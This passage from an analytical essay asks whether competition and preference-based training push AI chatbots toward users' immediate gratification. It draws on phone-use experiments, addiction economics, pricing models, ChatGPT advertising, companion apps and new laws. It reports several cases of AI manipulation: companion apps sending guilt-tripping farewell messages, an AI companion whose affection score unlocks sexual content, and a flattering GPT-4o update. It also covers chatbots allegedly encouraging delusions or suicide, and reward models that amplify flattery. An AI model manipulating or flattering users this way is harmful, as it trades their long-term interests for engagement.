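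People who choose in advance can still be influenced by how they feel when they choose. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often. Their hunger that day had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later, but it affected their choice.

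### Paying to use a phone less

The best evidence on digital products comes from a field experiment that measured habit, self-control and people's predictions together. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020. Each participant installed an app that recorded what was on their phone's screen. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

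To test for habit, they offered a random quarter of the participants about $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This reduction made the apps less tempting even after the payments stopped. These participants used them 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

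To test self-control, the researchers gave people a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't remove one on impulse, though most could get extra time, in many cases after a short wait. Nobody was required or paid to set limits, yet 78% of those who had the tool were still using limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. When offered money to give up the tool for three weeks, people asked for $4.20 on average.

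Someone with a stable preference for immediate rewards would have no reason to set such limits or pay to keep them. Participants without the tool also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps and paid them for accurate predictions. Based on the table, we would expect this from people who foresee only some of their lapses.

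Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the use they studied, which is about twice what the limits achieved. The difference comes from habit. In its first three weeks, the tool reduced use by 24 minutes a day. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, every minute of daily use sustains a habit that adds about half a minute more. Removing 24 minutes would therefore eventually remove another 12, then another 6 and so on, which comes to

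24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

or 31% of the original 153.

The 22-minute effect was measured, but the 48-minute figure was partly calculated. If the calculation were right, the effect of the limits should have grown each week as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, which would hide the effect of a weakening habit. People also spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same phone. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, which they can't have done if people could still ask for more time. Most of the researchers' alternative methods gave a figure higher than 31%.

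An average also hides large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy paper also called *Digital addiction*, estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the study, 42% said they used their phones about the right amount.

The harm was modest for most people. Participants who were paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The researchers found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. They estimated the average loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and noted that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it. These results cover only a few weeks of reduced use by adults in 2020,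 before short videos spread to every platform and ChatGPT existed.

The 2026 paper also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. People who expect an engaging feature want to allow themselves more time for it, while people who expect an addictive one want to limit their time. Both increase the time people spend on an app, so a company that measures only time can't tell whether a feature is addictive or engaging, or whether people like the app or only want it.

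### Rational addiction

Economists have a well-developed argument that even severe addiction needn't involve a lapse or a mistake. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, imagine a person who plans their whole life to make the total of

e^(−σ*t*) · *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*)

over time as large as possible. Here *c* is how much they consume of the addictive good, *y* is everything else they consume, and *S* is a stock of past consumption, which grows with each use and fades with time. The first factor is exponential discounting in continuous form, and a larger σ (sigma) means less concern for the future. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes the person worse off but also makes the next dose more desirable. They know all this and treat the later harm as part of the price. If they start anyway, it is because they think the good is worth it.

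The theory explains much of what addicts do. When the link between past and present use is strong enough, consumption above a certain threshold keeps growing, while consumption below it dwindles to nothing. A period of stress can push someone over the threshold, and they may stay addicted after the stress has gone. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up heroin in Vietnam. Because use on one day makes use on the next more attractive, the best way to end a strong addiction is to stop all at once. A person can choose to do this, accepting short-term pain for a larger gain later.

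Becker and Murphy also respond to the objection that addicts are often miserable. They argue that misery may have led addicts to the drug, and that addicts would be even unhappier without it. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. On this view, the person who is up at two in the morning has traded sleep for something they value more, and an outsider who calls the choice harmful just values sleep differently.

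One prediction of the theory has held up well. If smokers look ahead, they should cut down as soon as they hear of a future price rise, because smoking now will make them want cigarettes later, when they cost more. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that cigarette consumption fell in the months between the passage of American state cigarette taxes and the date they took effect, so smokers were taking some account of the future.

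But a person can look ahead and still fail to keep to a plan. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model of smoking and found that smokers would still respond to an announced tax, so similarly that their data couldn't distinguish the two models. The choice of model still matters a great deal for policy. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that smokers do themselves around $30 of harm per pack, about 100 times the estimated harm to others. Smokers who keep to their plans have already taken the $30 into account, so a tax need only cover the harm to others. If smokers have even modest present bias, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher.

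Commitment devices do distinguish the two models. A person who always keeps to their plans gains nothing by removing an option, since they could just not choose it. The participants who gave up money to keep limits on their phones therefore do not fit Becker and Murphy's model. They also did little to prepare for the bonus. They knew about it three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that using the apps less would weaken the habit, so a fully rational addict would have started cutting down early, by about 16 minutes a day. Shortly before the payments began, they had cut their use by about 2 minutes a day.

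Rational addiction may still fairly describe the many participants who were content with their use. Even then, it doesn't refute premise 2. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their idea of rationality is weak and allows a person to give the future almost no weight. Someone who consistently ignores the next ten years still has to live through them, perhaps in poor health. Whether that choice was against the person's interests depends on whether interests are just whatever the person wanted when they chose.

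### Is there a rational self underneath?

Infante and colleagues object more fundamentally to the idea that economists can separate a person's real preferences from their errors. Many behavioural economists try to work out what someone would have chosen with complete information, attention and self-control, and treat that as what the person truly wants. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They think it assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have found no such thing.

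In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it so much more, but we can't tell from this which figure is mistaken.

They then imagine a man named Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Joe's double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact about nutrition. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may still not settle which matters more. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. In that case, perfecting Joe's reasoning doesn't reveal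 a hidden preference for fruit, because Joe has no such preference.

This objection also applies to the chatbot example. Treating β = 0.7 as a defect and β = 1 as the person's true view assumes from the start that the planner's preferences should prevail. Dividing the mind into a fast, impulsive system and a slow, reflective one does little to justify that assumption. Infante and colleagues point out that the slow system probably evolved later, as an addition to the fast one, so there is little reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

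Defenders of purification have tried to justify it without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then judge Joe's preferences by their coherence without supposing that a coherent Joe is hidden inside him. However, there may be several ways to make Joe's preferences coherent, and he would eat more cake under some than under others.

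According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence about what is good for a person, rather than thinking that well-being consists in satisfying them. On this view, choices that someone makes while inattentive or addicted are weaker evidence. In their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. If Hausman is right, we can ask whether the late nights are good for someone without first discovering what they "really" want, but we then need some other account of what is good for them.

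The phone experiment also avoids the most serious part of the objection. The people who used the apps set their own limits on them and kept those limits for weeks, so nobody had to imagine what a perfect reasoner would do. Joe, by contrast, never asks the cafeteria to hide the cake. If he did, we would know that he had two conflicting preferences, but not which one should take priority.

### Why should the calmer judgement win?

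A person who wants to keep talking at midnight, despite resolving at lunchtime to go to bed early, also has reasons that count. They know how lonely they are and how good the conversation is, whereas they gave up nothing when they made the resolution. They are no more impartial the next morning, when they feel the tiredness but no longer the pleasure.

A judgement does not gain authority just by coming later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he does ask in middle age, calmly and aware of the facts, it is far from obvious that she should agree.

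The traditional argument for restraint is that all the moments of a life matter equally. Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and it makes the chat a loss of 2 units. Parfit asks why people must be neutral between times if they needn't be neutral between themselves and others. If they may care more about their own pain than a stranger's, perhaps they may also care more about tonight than tomorrow. Sidgwick's principle is attractive, but rejecting it isn't a logical error.

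Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on Sidgwick's principle. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that people resist temptation by treating a series of choices as one. At midnight, tonight's chat is worth +1.6 to the person in our example, but each later night's chat is worth −1.4, because it is still in the future. If they had to choose between chatting on all of the next three nights, including tonight, and chatting on none of them, chatting on all three would be worth 1.6 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.2. They would therefore choose none, even by their own preferences at midnight, when the temptation is greatest.

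This makes the case for restraint strongest for repeated choices, such as those about using phones and chatbots. The argument doesn't apply to a choice that comes only once, such as staying up with an old friend who is leaving in the morning. People can't foresee every such occasion when they make a plan. The 2026 paper describes one way to handle this. Some participants in the phone experiment could override a limit, but only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. A craving may well pass in that time, while a good reason for using the app will usually remain. Whether an AI system should impose such a delay on someone who hasn't asked for it is a separate question about paternalism.

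The choice of theory matters less for the people who are worst off. Infante and colleagues allow that a model of two conflicting systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. At the other extreme, people who lose only a few minutes a day have little conflict to resolve. Premise 2 is therefore true of some people on almost any view, and how many more it covers depends on how much authority their plans have over their impulses. The phone experiment suggests that many people would like some help keeping to their plans, but that most of them are losing time and concentration rather than anything as serious as their health or their families.

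## Do competitive markets reward immediate gratification?

According to premise 3, competition rewards AI products that satisfy people's desire for immediate gratification. The economist Robin Hanson objected to an early version of this claim in the comments on *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, Yudkowsky's essay about candy bars and video games. He argued that people who can't resist candy bars can choose to work where there are no candy machines. Economists who model such situations keep concluding that people need only a way to control themselves, unless they underestimate how weak-willed they will be. One reader replied that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout queue, where nobody can avoid it. Another answered that, in theory, a rival supermarket could win customers by hiding its candy.

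Hanson (2007) argued in *Bias on Self-Control Bias* that anyone who wants to restrict people's choices for the sake of their self-control has to assume that people misjudge their own weakness. He granted that a market might supply too few commitment devices even if people had no such bias, but thought regulation could encourage more of them in that case. His objection to restrictions therefore depends on how well people know themselves and on whether companies can make money by protecting them from temptation.

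### What companies charge people with present bias

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, worked out what a profit-seeking company would charge customers with present bias. The customer first signs a contract with a fixed fee and a price per use, and later decides on each occasion whether to use the product. If the harm comes later, as with gambling or shopping on credit, the company sets the price per use above what each use costs it. If the benefit comes later, as with a gym, it sets the price below cost. For a customer who understands their own bias, the most profitable price per use is

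*p* = *a* + (1 − β) · δ · *h*

Here *a* is the company's cost of supplying one use, and *h* is the later harm to the customer. A gym visit benefits the customer later, so *h* is negative and *p* falls below *a*.

In the late-night chat example, the person gets 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of tiredness tomorrow, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. If the chat costs nothing to supply, the formula gives a price of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units. At midnight the chat is worth 10 − 8.4 − 3.6 = −2, so the person goes to bed. If the chat would bring 15 units of pleasure, they would still pay and stay up. Someone who knows their weakness will like this contract because the price works as a commitment device, so the company can charge a higher fixed fee. The contract is like Hanson's supermarket with the hidden candy, and it is profitable in the model.

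Another customer signs up to use the chatbot during the day, sure they will never use it at midnight. They ignore the price of midnight chats because they don't expect to pay it. If the company charges 1 unit per midnight chat, the customer will pay it every night, since 10 − 8.4 − 1 = +0.6. Over 30 nights, the company collects 30 units that the customer never planned to spend, and the chats themselves leave the customer 60 units worse off.

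Competition gives the customer back the money but not the lost sleep. Rivals will cut their fixed fees to attract such a profitable customer, until the discount uses up the 30 units. A company that charged 3.6 units at midnight to keep the customer in bed would earn nothing then, so it couldn't afford the same discount. The customer sees no difference between the contracts except the fee, and would choose the rival's. In this example, competition rewards the more harmful contract, although no customer wants the harm.

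DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that present bias makes customers worse off only if they are at least partly unaware of it. They also predict that companies will make it hard to switch and will delay charges until after the customer has signed up. Their predictions match contracts for credit cards, gambling, gyms, mobile phones and several other products. But we can't tell from these contracts how many customers are unaware, because the price per use moves in the same direction whether or not customers are aware of their bias. Customers' behavior after signing is better evidence. In a 2006 study of American gyms, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members who paid more than $70 a month went about four times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

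*Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) added habit to this kind of model. Customers who foresee that using a product will change their tastes get a fixed fee and a single price per use. Those who don't get what Triviza calls a "bargain then rip-off" contract, which prices the first units below the cost of supplying them and later units above it. A free tier that runs out of messages just as the user has come to depend on it has the same structure, although companies also have innocent reasons to offer free samples.

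### How well people know their own weakness

Participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues underestimated their future use by only about 4%, but a small error can be expensive if a company designs its contract around it. In a 2010 model of credit markets by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, borrowers who are only slightly overconfident can lose a lot. Lenders offer them cheap loans with a large penalty for late payment, and the borrowers accept because they wrongly expect to pay on time.

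Some people make the opposite mistake and overestimate their self-control problems. Hanson complained that economists rarely study these people, and later cited a 2011 theoretical paper that explains how the mistake could happen. Someone who always uses a commitment device never discovers that they could have resisted temptation without it. A market that sold these people more commitment devices would be selling them something they didn't need.

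People who do want protection often choose the wrong kind. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in the Philippines in which a bank offered customers a savings plan with a penalty for missed deposits and let them choose the size of the penalty. More than half of those who signed up defaulted and paid it. John argues that they knew they had a problem but chose penalties too small to overcome it, so they were fined without forming a savings habit.

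A commitment device also fails if a competitor offers the same temptation without one. A person can ask one chatbot company to lock them out after eleven, but they can still open other chatbots, most of which are free. People in the phone experiment likewise moved some of their time to other apps. More competitors make it harder for any one company to sell effective protection, unless the lock covers the whole phone.

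Hanson is right that markets can serve people who know their weakness for immediate gratification and can commit in advance to resisting it. For everyone else, the models support premise 3, but only for products whose use earns the company money.

### Products that users wish did not exist

A popular product can also make people worse off without any lapse of self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much each student would need, or would pay, to have all participants deactivate together in a larger study, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at the university could be recruited.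 The procedure involved real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

| Average for active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit after other participants had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for all participants to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay something for this | 60% | 46% |

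Economists usually treat the amounts in the first row as a product's value to its users. But a student who quits alone is still on a campus where everyone else uses TikTok. If TikTok's existence leaves a user $24 worse off, and quitting alone would leave them another $55 worse off, then being left out costs them $79 compared with a world without the app. Students who used a platform they would rather nobody had most often gave fear of missing out as their reason. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the average amount students would pay to switch TikTok off rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included.

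The sample was not typical of all users. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Students may also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can use or ignore without much effect on their friends. Users put a large positive value on the apps' existence, so general dislike can't explain the whole result.

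According to economists at the University of New South Wales, popular people join such networks first and draw in others, and "resistors" who dislike the platform eventually sign up because staying away hurts their social lives too much (UNSW, 2026). A company can therefore increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which marks out people without an iPhone by showing texts from Android phones in green bubbles.

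Chatbots are less likely to create this kind of trap, because people don't usually feel left out when others use ChatGPT, but competition at school or work could create similar pressure. A student who would prefer that nobody used AI for essays may still use it if classmates are getting better marks that way. The TikTok results don't measure how common this is, but they show that heavy use and willingness to pay are poor evidence that a product makes its users better off.

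### What an extra hour of use is worth to an AI company

A social media company earns more when people spend longer on its platform, but an AI company may not. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and access to its models, which developers pay for by use. Each gives the company a different reason to care how long people use its products.

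Customers on a flat subscription pay the same however much they use the product, while the company pays for the computing power behind every answer. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it much more than expected. Later that year Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced weekly limits on its paid plans. It said that some people were running its coding tool around the clock, and that one subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

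In DellaVigna and Malmendier's terms, a flat subscription is priced like a gym membership, with each use below cost. The most profitable subscriber in any month is therefore one who pays but hardly uses the service. A company in this position has no reason to prolong a conversation and would prefer to answer the question well and briefly. It still has a reason to encourage regular use, because people cancel subscriptions they have forgotten about. Free users cost money and pay nothing, but some will later upgrade, and a company that needs investors benefits from reporting many users.

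Advertising changes this calculation because each visit can earn money. It also removes the protection of a price per use. The person in the midnight example would stay in bed if a chat cost them 3.6 units, but nothing discourages them if an advertiser pays instead.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once described advertising much as its critics do. In October 2024, he told a Harvard audience that he hated ads, found combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling", and regarded them as a "last resort" (Tubefilter, 2026). He said they put a user's incentives at odds with the company's. At the time, he planned for rich people to keep paying so that others could use ChatGPT for free.

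OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for American adults on the free tier and on ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will be labelled and will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that some paid plans will remain free of ads. It also pledges not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. It keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, including mental health, and from users it believes are under 18.

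By the end of August, ChatGPT's ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. It had more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, though that spike may not last.

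These sums are still small for a product with more than a billion weekly users. Even $3 billion a year is less than $3 per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned nearly $50 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily. OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on advertising yet, but it could gain a lot by getting better at it.

The way OpenAI charges advertisers weakens the link between its revenue and the time people spend on ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. Someone who asks about suitcases and buys one within two minutes is worth more to an advertiser than someone who talks about a break-up all night. The greater risk may therefore be that ChatGPT encourages people to buy things, not that it keeps them awake. Encouraging impulse purchases would also serve immediate demand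 at the expense of users' long-term interests.

OpenAI's safeguard against this is to keep advertising separate from answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and suggest candidate ads. Advertisers can't change the reply in this design, but the reply can still affect advertising revenue, because a user who has just read an enthusiastic answer about kitchen gadgets is more likely to click on an ad for one. This separation works only if nobody at OpenAI uses advertising results to decide how ChatGPT should answer.

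Users might not notice if that changed. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues, 179 people used chatbots that had either no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads woven into the answers. People struggled to spot the unlabelled ads and rated those answers more highly. After learning about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. OpenAI has ruled out ads of this kind, but the result makes its March report that tests had shown "no impact on consumer trust metrics" less reassuring (OpenAI, 2026). Such metrics reflect how users feel about ads, which may have little to do with how ads affect them.

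Critics doubt that the promises will survive commercial pressure. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy above profit if its maker trained it to earn advertising revenue. Advertisers are adding to the pressure. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies complained publicly, shortly before the August announcement, that ChatGPT ads were not performing well. OpenAI said in that announcement that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, but did not say what these would be.

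In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that advertising would give it a reason to maximise time and return visits when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It made the same point in Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI's Altman called the company "dishonest" and replied, according to AIChief, that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI gives free access to everyone. Both companies had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it gives up little by refusing ads. Altman's reply still has some force, because a ban on advertising would leave many people with a worse chatbot or none, and they might be right to prefer the ads.

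Meta takes a third approach. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can therefore earn money from a conversation that contains no ads, by using it to make its other advertising more effective.

### Companion apps

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, fit premise 3 best because they sell the relationship itself. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is finished when the spreadsheet works, but a conversation with a companion has no natural end. The companies earn money from subscriptions or purchases that people make because they feel attached.

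Some designs reward attachment directly. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an animated companion named Ani with an affection score. The score rises when the user talks to Ani in ways the character is designed to favour, and higher levels unlock more sexual behaviour. This system resembles the scores and intermittent rewards that Yudkowsky listed among the tricks of video games.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells from users of six popular companion apps. In around two in five, the app replied with a message designed to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. The effect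 was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, so the messages increased use without giving people more pleasure, much as brain stimulation can produce wanting without liking.

The same study contains evidence against premise 3. People who noticed the manipulation said they were more likely to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. One of the six apps, a wellness product named Flourish, showed no sign of the tactic, so the market doesn't force every company to use it. Many companion apps lose most of their users fairly quickly anyway. A company that expects customers to leave within a few months has less to lose by annoying them, so high turnover could encourage manipulation as well as result from it.

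Customers can also punish a company for becoming more restrained. Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, removed erotic conversations in early 2023 after an Italian regulator took action against it. Many users were distraught, and within weeks the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Some of these users may have wanted to keep a relationship they valued on reflection, while others may have wanted to keep a habit they wished they didn't have, but the company had the same commercial reason to give in to both groups.

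### What people use chatbots for

The largest study of actual AI use suggests that companion apps are a poor guide to the whole market, because most people don't use AI mainly for gratification. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages from consumer accounts, without any person reading them. Nearly 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

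Anthropic published similar findings for Claude in the same year. It classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional, including requests for advice about relationships, and less than 0.5% as companionship or role play. These figures contradict a widely quoted *Harvard Business Review* ranking from 2025 that put therapy and companionship first. The ranking was based on online discussions, where people are more likely to describe life-changing uses of a chatbot than routine ones such as shortening an email.

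ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even 1.9% comes to around 340 million. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the share has not changed, that is now about 1.5 million people a week. Teenagers may differ from the adults in these studies. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in 2025 that 72% of the roughly 1,000 American teenagers it surveyed had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Its definition included general chatbots if teenagers used them for company.

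The subject of a conversation is also an imperfect guide to whether it served the user's long-term interests. A student who has ChatGPT write an essay is using it for "writing", but may be giving up learning for a free evening. The user who asked about deceiving a girlfriend was seeking practical guidance but got flattery. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. ChatGPT became more of a consumer product, but we can't tell from this whether people were wasting their time.

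Their results count against a strong reading of premise 3. Most people who use the world's most popular AI product use it to get something done, and a product that was pleasant but useless would lose them. Competition for these users rewards usefulness. It also rewards gratification when that is compatible with usefulness or when users can't tell the two apart.

### Accuracy, trust and repeat customers

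Businesses have stronger reasons than most consumers to notice when an AI system is wrong. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000, after a report it had prepared using AI was found to contain invented references. A firm in that position will pay more for a model that doesn't invent references. Errors are even easier to notice in software, because they can make a program fail its tests.

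The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that performance mattered more to them than price. Companies usually moved to the newest models even when older ones had become much cheaper. Such buyers make up a large and profitable market in which flattery gives a model little advantage.

Even professionals can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but buyers who make such errors will sometimes pay for tools that only make them feel more productive.

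A business also buys AI for its own purposes, which may differ from those of the people who use it. A casino that orders a chatbot for customers will insist that it report account balances accurately, but may also want it to persuade customers to place another bet. Business demand protects users' long-term interests only when the business and the user want the same thing.

Wanting customers to come back also gives consumer companies a reason for restraint. Suppose a customer pays $8 a month and would normally stay for another 20 months, bringing in $160. A manipulative feature that drives away 5% of customers then costs the company an average of $8 per customer, and is worth adding only if it earns more than that. If only one in ten of the customers who would otherwise leave notices the harm and blames the product, the cost falls to 80 cents. The numbers are invented, but the example shows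 why a company's concern for its reputation protects customers much better against harms they can see.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, after users complained publicly and posted absurd examples. Milder flattery may escape notice or even increase loyalty, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests. In that case, the customers it harms keep using the product.

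### Laws and lawsuits

Governments can make harm expensive for a company even when customers don't notice it. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and $1,000 is more than a subscriber pays for ten years of ChatGPT Go.

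An earlier version of the bill dealt more directly with the incentive that premise 3 describes. It would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging excessive engagement, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law lets a company make its companion as compelling as it can, provided that it makes the required disclosures and follows the safety rules. It does not require the company to show a reminder to a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night.

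New York has required similar disclosures and a procedure for suicidal users since November 2025. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, though proving this about an ordinary companion app would be difficult. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 go further. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid companies from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. A rule about design goals addresses the incentive, but to enforce it, regulators would have to find out what a company intended.

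Lawsuits have already led Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, to change its product. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to the suicide or serious harm of their children. In November 2025, with cases pending and regulators asking questions, the company stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Competition alone had not led it to give up these users, who were among its most devoted. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with the families.

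Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. As Tech Policy Press reported that month, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

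Even if the states win, the suits would mainly raise the cost to companies of severe harms that someone can document. An adult who loses an hour of sleep each night to a chatbot has little evidence to bring to court and little reason to sue. Most allegations against OpenAI concern the kind of spectacular failure that Yudkowsky expected regulators to pursue. Taxes or design rules could reach the milder harms, and Bursztyn and colleagues recommend considering both for social media. For chatbots, regulators would first need a way to distinguish the hours users are glad to have spent from those they would have paid to avoid.

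## How users' immediate reactions become a training target

A developer who trains a chatbot on user behaviour faces the same problem as those regulators. The data record what people clicked and how long they stayed, but not whether they were glad afterwards. According to premise 4, AI systems trained and selected on immediate reactions take immediate gratification as their target. Whether they do depends on what the training signal records and how much weight it has relative to the rest of the training.

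### From a choice between two answers to a score

Suppose that 100 raters compare two replies to the user who deceived a girlfriend. Reply A is flattering and reply B is blunt, and 65 raters prefer A. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If *P* is the probability that the scores give to a rater preferring A, they maximise

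65 · ln *P* + 35 · ln(1 − *P*).

The slope of this expression is 65/*P* − 35/(1 − *P*), which is zero when *P* is 0.65. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, known as the Bradley-Terry model, then gives

*r(A)* − *r(B)* = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62.

The reward model is a neural network that scores far more replies than people have compared, so it only approximates the raters' judgments.

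The 0.62 score doesn't reflect what happened to the user later or how strongly the raters felt. It would be the same if 65 raters slightly preferred the flattering reply and 35 thought it would wreck the relationship.

The next step, training the language model to score highly, can turn this modest majority into almost uniform behaviour. If the penalty for differing from the original model has weight κ (kappa), the best solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by

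(65/35)^(1/κ).

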